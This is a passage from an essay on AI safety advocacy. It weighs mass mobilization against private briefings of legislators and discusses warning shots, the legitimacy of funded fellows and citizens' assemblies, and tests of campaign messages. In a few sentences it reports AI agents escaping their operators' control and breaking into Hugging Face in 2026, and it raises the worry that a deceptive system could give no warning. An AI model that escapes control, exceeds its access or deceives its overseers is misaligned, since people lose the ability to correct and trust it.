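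So a movement can go from a written proposal to a victory in the House in about three years. The nuclear freeze campaign could not have done this by recruiting people one at a time. Churches, peace groups, doctors' organizations and New England town meetings joined as whole bodies and brought their members. The teachers' and actors' unions that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration could speed up an AI campaign in the same way, if their members cared enough to act. But by 1980 Americans had lived with the bomb for 35 years, and nobody had to explain to them what a nuclear war was.

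The freeze campaign's effect on policy was much slower and harder to see. The House resolution was not binding, and within weeks the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected a freeze that October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze.

But Reagan's government did open talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives antinuclear movements in America and Europe much of the credit. Other explanations emphasize Gorbachev's rise to power and Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons. These causes are hard to separate, since protest may have made it easier for Reagan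 to act on an inclination he already had.

If the movement does deserve credit, it got talks in about two years and a treaty in seven. That pace is far too slow if AI takes over AI research in 2027, unless talks alone would do some good, but it is quick if that happens in the 2040s.

### Whether persuading officials is really faster

One person can brief many legislators quickly. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes running ControlAI's work in Canada as a "one-man army". He held his first meeting in July 2025, and by late November 2026 he had briefed more than 135 legislators, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement. A single volunteer handing out flyers is unlikely to have had as much influence in those sixteen months.

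A signature on a statement doesn't restrain a company, though. To compare the two strategies fairly, advocates have to count the time from the first meeting until somebody enforces a rule. California's legislators took up SB 1047 in February 2024, and the milder law that eventually replaced it came into force in January 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and companies won't have to meet its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Regulators then have to hire people who understand the models, and companies can challenge the regulators in court.

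A law won by a movement would have to go through the same stages. Suppose, for illustration, that convincing enough legislators takes one year through private briefings and three years through a movement, and that passing and enforcing the law takes three years either way. The briefings then take four years in total and the movement takes six, so the movement takes one and a half times as long to get the law enforced, compared with three times as long to convince the legislators. If public pressure shortens the passage of the law by two years, the difference disappears. And if the legislators who agree in private never act, as da Rui and Fournes fear, the briefings produce no law.

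Elite persuasion is clearly the faster way to win measures that don't need a legislature. President Biden signed his executive order on AI eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first deadlines in the White House accord of September 2026 fall about three months after its signing. These measures are the easiest for a government or company to abandon, but someone who thinks the dangerous period starts in 2027 might sensibly prefer a promise that lasts two years to a statute that won't pass for four years.

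### Preparing for a warning shot

A movement might not have to grow steadily. Many organizers expect a warning shot, a visible AI incident short of catastrophe that quickly changes public or official opinion. On this view, groups should organize before the incident, even if they stay small until then.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how Congress responds to "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, an established community of scientists and engineers used the attention to press for measures that would reduce the damage from future ones. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

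John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why preparation matters. In his account, a policy window opens when officials recognize a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the political mood is favorable, all at once. The window usually closes soon, so advocates need to have their solution ready and attach it to whatever problem officials have just noticed. For example, members of Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, so they did not have to start from scratch when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and they passed a law the next year.

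Both books support being prepared, but not mass mobilization in particular. Birkland's earthquake experts had hardly any public following. Da Rui and Fournes take the case for having members ready from Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016). The Englers describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when one event brings out crowds far larger than a movement's normal base and briefly makes unlikely changes possible. Da Rui and Fournes add that only a movement that already exists can use such a moment.

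Some of the necessary capacities take a long time to build. Volunteers need practice before they can train newcomers. At PauseAI's first organizing conference, in 2025, some participants had already met policymakers and run a small group for half a year, while others still felt awkward telling their families about AI risk. Contacts in legislators' offices also take time to develop. ControlAI needed about a year to get its first hundred British signatures. Drafting a bill takes legal work that nobody can do well in the week after an attack. LawAI could analyze Senator Blackburn's compromise overnight only because its lawyers already knew the subject.

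An organization can improvise a protest much more easily. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers and local residents demonstrated at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026, on the day the company's shares began trading. The organizers wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) recounts that they planned it only a couple of days ahead and still drew a good crowd and press coverage.

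But Tadepalli thought the protest's message was muddled. Some signs demanded regulation, while others made jokes that only people close to the industry would understand. One speaker got cheers for shouting "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli worried that a reporter would see the protest as a squabble among insiders. More preparation might have helped, but it wouldn't have solved the deeper problem that many of the protesters liked the people they were protesting against.

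Advance warnings could also work without a mass movement. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about and did nothing to prevent. A legislator who ignores a letter today may therefore worry about it after an incident, because a journalist could find it. This is a reason to write early, even if the first reply is a form letter.

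### When a shock brings bad policy, or none

The plan assumes there will be a warning shot. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the world is likely to suffer a small pandemic or asteroid strike before a huge one, but that a disaster from misaligned AI may be all or nothing. If so, advocates who wait for the public to become concerned could wait until it is too late. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their operators' control without killing anyone, and governments took notice, which is some evidence against Ord's concern. Still, a future system that is good at deceiving people might give no such warning.

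A shock can also fail to change the law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The next day, a mother started a gun-control group, Moms Demand Action. Four months later, a Senate bill to expand background checks on gun buyers fell short of the 60 votes it needed, even though polls showed overwhelming support. Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, nine and a half years after Sandy Hook and following another school massacre. By then Moms Demand Action was a large national organization, and it may well have helped. But it had the kind of head start that da Rui and Fournes want only for the second shock.

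The opposite danger is that Congress acts too fast. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Few legislators had time to study it. Officials had wanted some of its powers for years and had proposals ready, as Kingdon advises. AI companies, which have more lawyers than safety advocates do, can also keep proposals ready.

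A frightening incident might even speed up the race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans demanded more missiles and rockets, not an agreement to stop. An AI-assisted attack from China could have a similar effect now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. That reaction would be less likely if a treaty had already been drafted and some Republicans already persuaded, though it could still happen.

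### The September 2026 surge as a test

Advocates got something close to a warning shot on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed in the post that put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios reporter Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had also given up his equity to leave, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting the company's stock.

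The Anthropic insider's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The article attributes the post's effect to Hubinger's quick support, since Congress had done little after earlier warnings from insiders such as Geoffrey Hinton. That may be right, but the timing also helped, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra five days earlier and its agents had broken into Hugging Face over the summer.

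It is much less clear that the post changed anything in the Senate. The News International credits it with bringing Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune together on their AI safety bill, but the article appeared four days after the resignation, and three senators with such different views are unlikely to have agreed on a bill from scratch in that time. The attention may have sped up talks that had already begun. The talks soon stalled, and by early December Congress had not passed a law.

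The quickest official response was the White House's voluntary accord, three weeks after Coxon's post. That same month, British legislators who wanted to ban superintelligence had a bill to support because ControlAI had already drafted one. Both episodes fit the view that a shock mostly helps people who already have access to decision-makers or a written proposal, and neither shows that a mass membership was necessary.

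Money is the easiest gain to measure. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent about $48 million supporting candidates in the 2026 elections, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million. The $48 million covers the whole election cycle, so much of it probably predates Coxon's resignation. But Hashim and Irwin found signs of new money in October, including $4 million spent by a recently formed group, Tomorrow Together.

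The other side was having trouble raising money. Leading the Future, the industry's best-known election fund, had started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations between July and September, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Hashim and Irwin blame the fundraising trouble on the fund's partisan mistakes as well as the summer's incidents. The fund still had more than $20 million to spend.

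Some candidates also took bolder positions. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". Election spending and candidates' promises are hard to assign to one strategy. Both put pressure on politicians through voters, as a movement does, but a few hundred well-paid AI researchers can fund an advertising campaign without recruiting volunteers.

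There is much less evidence of new members. On September 10 someone named Courtney, horrified by the news from Anthropic, started a petition to the Senate on the messaging service Resistbot. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* collected at least 645 signatures towards a goal of 1,000. One person's petition is a poor measure of the national mood, but it shows how few people in a huge audience take political action when no large organization is ready to collect names. PauseAI, which had spent three years preparing for this kind of moment, had forecast that its money would run out the following month.

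Other organizers were still getting started in November. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) announced Firebell, a group whose members would endorse a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and then recruit more people. Grace wrote the memo on November 17, ten weeks after Coxon's post, and had not yet settled on the statement. If the group had existed in August, it could have given a great many alarmed people something to join. On November 25, Gates wanted money to reach grassroots groups within weeks, because hiring and training take time even after a donor agrees.

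A few people did become much more committed. On December 2, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. But *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) finds a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their willingness to take drastic measures.

Three months is a short trial, and the membership groups began it with very little money, so their modest results don't prove that a better-funded movement would have failed. The results do suggest that attention fades faster than a new organization can form. One campaign has begun collecting the information it would need next time. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a pledge for a global slowdown, promoted by online video creators who say they have more than 300 million subscribers combined. It asks signers for a postal code so that the Center for AI Safety can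 send each signature to the right representative. A legislator could then see how many signers live in her district, and organizers could see how many live in each district.

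## The democratic legitimacy of expert influence and of movements

Even if one strategy is faster, people can object that nobody gave its supporters the right to decide for everyone else. Critics say this about activists as well as experts who advise governments in private.

### Three grounds for legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people. A decision has input legitimacy if the people it affects had a say in it, usually through elections, and output legitimacy if the result serves them. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the vote and the result. It depends on whether officials are competent, answer for their actions, work openly and listen to everyone with a stake.

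Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may accept a central bank they never voted for if it keeps prices stable. Good procedure can't compensate in the same way, since a well-run committee doesn't make a bad law acceptable. But a secretive or corrupt procedure makes people doubt both the vote and the result.

| Ground | Elite persuasion | Mass mobilization |
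| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Voters chose the legislator but not her advisers | Anyone can join, but few do |
| Throughput | Depends on whether advisers disclose their funding and critics get a hearing | Depends on whether organizers disclose their funding and members can change the demands |
| Output | Good if the experts are right and officials follow their advice | Good if the demand fits the danger |

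### The dispute over funded fellows

Critics of elite persuasion say that a small, privately funded group of similar people is shaping rules that bind everyone. The best-known version of this charge is a Politico story by Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It concerned Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that had set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of technology fellows. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, paid the fellows' salaries while they worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as a 1970 law allows.

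Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license for advanced AI work, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Some critics saw a financial conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Moskovitz replied that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropy, and the foundation said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also publicly opposed licensing, which is some evidence against the idea that it was meant to protect Anthropic.

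But a donor can want a particular policy without making money from it. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought congressional fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. Open Philanthropy openly wanted Washington to take catastrophic risk seriously, so Moskovitz's pledge does not resolve Stretton's objection.

Another complaint was secrecy. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That charge is too strong for the fellowships, because Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. It better fits another episode in Bordelon's story. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to members of another donor network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it "off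 the public internet". RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, explained that the document was not final, but keeping it private still prevented outsiders from reading the proposal and objecting to it.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. In a 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Some fellows have since published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

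The same article, which appeared about two years after Bordelon's, reported that nine fellows worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call the program partisan. But the newspaper also found that many fellows got permanent government jobs afterwards, and that two had worked on export controls, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

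By 2026 the dispute had spread well beyond fellowships. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online attacked the outside evaluators who test AI companies' models, calling the field "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Officials in the Trump administration denounced effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which about 70 percent of respondents leaned left, 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32. Horizon's fellows are not all effective altruists, but the charge that much of the AI safety community is alike has some basis.

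### Whether experts may act ahead of the public

Defenders of the fellowships answer that democracies have always relied on expert advice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s. In a profile of Horizon, The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that policymakers had already struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Congress had its own advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that corporate lobbyists easily overpower offices that have no experts of their own, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

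This is a good argument for having expert advisers, but a weaker one for letting a single foundation pay so many of them. A senator can judge advice better if she also hears from people who disagree with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that Congress would focus on AI only once, so whoever influenced it then would crowd out problems such as bias and privacy.

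Defenders also say elected officials still make the decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's office told Bordelon that the senator "is the decider". The record supports this, at least on licensing. Congress had not passed a licensing law by early December 2026, more than three years after fellows arrived in the offices of some of its most influential members on AI. The fellows may have had more influence over which proposals senators considered, and voters can't easily hold anyone responsible for that.

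The boldest defense of expert influence appeals to output legitimacy, the idea that good results can make a decision legitimate. If AI could kill everyone, a government may have to act before most voters understand why. If it waited, a few unelected companies would go on deciding how much risk everyone bears, so the public still wouldn't be making the decision.

Genetically modified food tests this principle because most people disagreed with the experts. In a Pew survey published in 2015, 88 percent of scientists said such food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. American regulators had let it be sold without special labels in the 1990s. The scientists seem to have been right, since a large review by the National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that it was less safe than other food. But many people resented not being told what they were eating, and Congress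 voted that year to require disclosure. The policy did well on output but badly on throughput, and the poor procedure prolonged the dispute.

Letting experts overrule the public in order to restrict AI could backfire if the experts are less worried than the public. Pew found in 2025 that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. A general rule of deferring to experts might therefore let companies develop AI faster than most people want.

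Advocates could defend a narrower rule based on what people can undo. If the government halts a kind of AI development for two years and the experts turn out to be wrong, voters lose two years of benefits and can then lift the halt, but nobody could reverse an extinction. That is a decent argument for a temporary restriction that legislators must vote to renew, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban or for a halt that supporters keep extending without going back to the voters.

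The public may already be ready for stronger rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Each policy favored either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. The researchers varied these features independently to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favored safety over innovation. Government control and international rules each made a difference of only about 3 points.

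People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. If legislators resemble them, an expert who persuades a legislator to care more about safety may be moving her closer to her voters. This evidence is indirect because the policies dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, not human extinction. It also offers less support for a treaty, since Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

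### Whom activists represent

Activists choose themselves, just as advisers do. The people who pledged to join MIRI's march were not a random sample of Americans. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), a large study of political participation in the United States, Verba, Schlozman and Brady found that people who take part in politics tend to be richer and better educated than those who don't. A movement that succeeds as a focused minority, as corn growers do, has particularly weak input legitimacy, because it wins by caring more about its issue than everybody else does.

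Polls can show a legislator whether the minority's views are widely shared. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. AI safety activists are fairly representative on that general point, but they may be less so on particular policies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support even for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, but few respondents can have read the bill or thought about what they would lose from a pause.

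Activists have less power than advisers to impose their views. A marcher can only ask a legislator to act, and the legislator may lose a few votes by ignoring her, while a fellow in a Senate office may help write the bill. So there is a case for holding the fellow to a higher standard of disclosure, even if both care about the same danger.

How a movement makes decisions also affects its legitimacy. Union members usually elect their leaders, so a union that endorses an AI law has some claim to speak for its members. A small paid team now runs PauseAI, which may have made it more effective, but supporters who want to change its demands have to persuade those few employees.

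Some donors fund both experts and public campaigns. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review article (Wang, 2026), describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. One of Wang's main examples is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize the letter, and Wang traces their funding and their leaders' careers to effective altruism.

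Wang makes a good case that the organizers knew one another and shared donors. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was real, and OpenAI had disclosed it only a week before the letter. The employees also had their own reasons to sign, since they could see the technology up close.

Company money raises a harder problem. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). An AI company is therefore helping to fund a campaign to build public support for rules it would have to follow. It may do so out of real concern, but it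 also gets some influence over which rules voters hear about.

### Sponsored support and the word "manufactured"

Leicht argues that sponsorship can damage even the support that nobody paid for. A politician who gets 5,000 calls about AI cares less about the callers' votes than about what the calls suggest about other voters. If she learns that donors created the group behind the calls, she can infer much less from them. She usually can't tell recruited callers from those who would have called anyway, so she discounts them all.

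Probability theory gives the same result. Let B mean that many of her voters care enough about AI to vote on it, and let C mean that her office gets a wave of calls. After the calls, her confidence in B should be

P(B | C) = P(C | B) × P(B) / [P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B)]

Suppose she is initially 30 percent confident that her voters care that much. She thinks such a wave of calls is 80 percent likely if they do and 10 percent likely if they don't, so the calls should raise her confidence to 77 percent. Now suppose a well-funded group is known to organize calls, so the probabilities rise to 90 and 60 percent. The same wave then raises her confidence only to 39 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a sponsor can produce more calls while making each one weaker evidence of how much voters care.

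Polls can't fully repair this, because they mostly measure whether constituents are concerned, and she doubts how much the issue matters to them. Organizers can do more by helping constituents send signals that are hard to buy. A letter from a nurse in her district explaining why the issue worries her is better evidence than a form email, even if a paid organizer suggested the letter.

Leicht made this argument in 2025, and opponents of AI regulation used a cruder version of it a year later. On September 18, 2026, protesters marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put "protests" in quotation marks. Welborn (2026) repeated the headline five days later on HotAir, another conservative site. The T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned the event, but nearly every march is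 planned. Matching clothes were one way the movements Tilly described showed unity, so the same display can make a group look serious to a sympathizer and fake to an opponent.

Other critics focused on funding. Crozier (2026) made the accusation in the title of *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In July, Curtis (2026) had made a similar claim about conservative opponents of data centers in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Donors have funded campaigns on AI but have not spent much on marches. PauseAI's entire budget for its first three years was less than 4 percent of what Public First Action set aside for conservatives alone.

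The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after the administration began criticizing effective altruism, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In February, seven months before the September protests, Pew had already found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the protests can't have created that opinion.

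Leicht was more worried about politicians, and the evidence about them is mixed. Hendrix reports that in September Trump complained of "negative forces that are bringing it up that shouldn't be bringing it up". Leicht predicted this kind of dismissal, in which a leader rejects a warning because of who is giving it. But two weeks later Trump signed the accord with the AI companies.

Astroturfing requires concealment, and the clearest recent case may come from the AI industry's side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favored the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, publishes Model Republic. Public First Action, by contrast,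 announced its conservative project itself. Voters can take a sponsor into account if they know about it, so safety groups have a good reason to name their donors before an opponent does.

### Citizens' assemblies as a third route

A citizens' assembly, whose members are neither professional advisers nor committed activists, avoids some of the problems of both strategies. Organizers invite people at random, choose a group that resembles the population, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and ask for their recommendations.

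Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs tried something close to this in March 2024, when scammers were using AI to fake celebrity endorsements in online advertisements. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers. From the people who volunteered, it chose about 450 who roughly matched the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, with software managing the discussion, and questioned experts. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to take responsibility for fraudulent ones. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included such duties.

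Only a small share of those who got a text message took part, so some self-selection remained. Fake advertisements are also an easy subject for an assembly, because everyone has seen them and hardly anyone defends them. An assembly on superintelligence would have to weigh experts' conflicting predictions about something that has never happened. Whoever chose the experts would have a lot of influence over the result, and AI companies and safety groups would both want to choose them.

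There is some evidence that Americans want a say over AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties said the American public should decide AI's future, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll was for Who Decides, a group that the New York legislator Alex Bores founded to give people that say. Billionaires are an easy option to reject, so the result is weak evidence that voters would also choose the public over scientists or Congress.

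The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues. People who want a say but have other worries might be happy to let a few hundred randomly chosen citizens study the question for them. But somebody first has to persuade a government to hold a citizens' assembly and take its advice seriously. In Britain, the protest group Extinction Rebellion made an assembly on climate change one of its main demands. In June 2019, two months after the group blocked roads and bridges in central London, six parliamentary committees commissioned one. The committees kept it advisory, but Extinction Rebellion had wanted the government to be led by the assembly's decisions.

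## Whether mass campaigns distort the argument

A campaigner with a leaflet has a stranger's attention for a few seconds and must leave out most of the argument. Critics of mass mobilization worry that the shortened version will be false, or that it will lead people to demand a policy that doesn't fit the danger. Members of a citizens' assembly, by contrast, hear balanced information before they recommend anything.

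### Simplifying, overstating and substituting

A campaigner can simplify a claim by leaving out detail while keeping it true. She can overstate it by dropping the uncertainty. Or she can replace the harm it describes with a different one that persuades people better. The leaflets in this table are invented, but they start from Evan Hubinger's real estimate of the risk of extinction.

| Form | Text of the leaflet |
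| --- | --- |
| Full claim | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. Other experts disagree. |
| Simplification | A leading AI researcher sees more than a one in ten chance that AI kills us all within ten years. |
| Overstatement | AI will kill us all within ten years. |
| Substitution | AI will take your job. |

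The simplified leaflet is true, but it could mislead a reader who assumes Hubinger's view is typical. In the surveys Katja Grace cited, the median machine learning researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, with no ten-year deadline. The substituted leaflet may also be true, since AI could well take the reader's job, but it misleads her about why the campaign exists.

Whether a claim is an overstatement depends on what the speaker believes. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to believing the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they are not exaggerating their own view. An organizer who thinks the chance is 10 percent exaggerates by printing that title on a banner. In the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one commenter wished the group were less certain about the risk and about whether pausing is a good idea.

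PauseAI's *Theory of Change* claims more public support than its evidence shows. It argues that the public already backs the group's proposal, since most people want AI to slow down. But the proposal is to halt frontier development worldwide, and someone who wants slower AI may not want that. Other polls do find majorities for a pause, so PauseAI may still be right about public opinion.

Online video gives people another reason to exaggerate. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp in Berkeley that brought in video creators to make existential risk mainstream. Its organizers measured success in views per dollar, and a video doesn't lose views for presenting a possibility as a certainty.

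Campaigners don't need to exaggerate to justify acting. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, refers to the common-sense principle that a larger harm deserves attention at a lower probability. Few people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Exaggerated claims are also more likely to be proved wrong. If campaigners say a catastrophe will happen within ten years and it doesn't, they were wrong, but an estimate of 10 percent could still have been right.

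### Which messages people prefer

Campaigners are tempted to substitute other concerns for extinction because extinction does badly when researchers test messages on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study by researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

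In the simplest version of this method, a message's score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest.

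The test can show that Americans find messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but not that extinction messages fail to move them. Someone who finds all four messages compelling still has to pick one as the least compelling. Because the "most" and "least" picks cancel out across the whole survey, some theme must score below zero even if every message would move people.

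Existential risk also ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health theme's score. Only three messages covered extinction, so better wording might have raised that theme's score.

The researchers offer psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. But the researchers concede that they inferred this from studies of other topics, and that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly on warnings about AI.

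A vivid message can also get more attention without changing the subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which every story about AI risk raised readers' concern. Stories with individual victims raised it more than stories with statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Human extinction has no victims yet, but a campaigner could tell the story of a researcher who gave up a fortune to warn people about it.

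### Whether preferences predict action

No one checked whether the 1,063 Americans later signed or wrote anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about job loss could therefore score highest in a test and still bring few people to a meeting.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure something closer to action. It described its plan in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on Manifund, and warned that messages that work in a controlled test may not work in a real campaign. In its trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, the lab measured how willing participants were to act after reading about AI's harms. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships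 38, and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, although signing a petition at the end of a survey takes very little effort.

Extinction came last in both countries, which makes the finding more credible. But jobs, the most popular theme in the United States, did only moderately well in Britain, and the most popular British theme was not among those tested in the United States. A campaign that chose its message by test results might therefore need a different message in each country.

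People may also be poor judges of what will move them. The climate group Extinction Rebellion worked with researchers on a field experiment that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. They compared advertisements that urged people to come to local events with ones that politely invited them. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said the gentler messages would move them, but the urgent ones worked better. This shows that a survey of preferences can mislead campaigners. The experiment tested the tone of climate advertisements, so it doesn't show that messages about extinction would work better than messages about jobs in a real AI campaign.

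The paper on the American test also cites web searches. Before September 2025, few people searched for "AI extinction", while news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots led to many more searches for "AI suicide" and, in August 2025, "AI regulation". But the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation a year later shows that extinction can also get attention when a credible insider raises it at the right moment. A message test doesn't account for who is speaking or when.

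### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics object even to accurate warnings about extinction because they think these draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such narratives distract individual readers from those harms.

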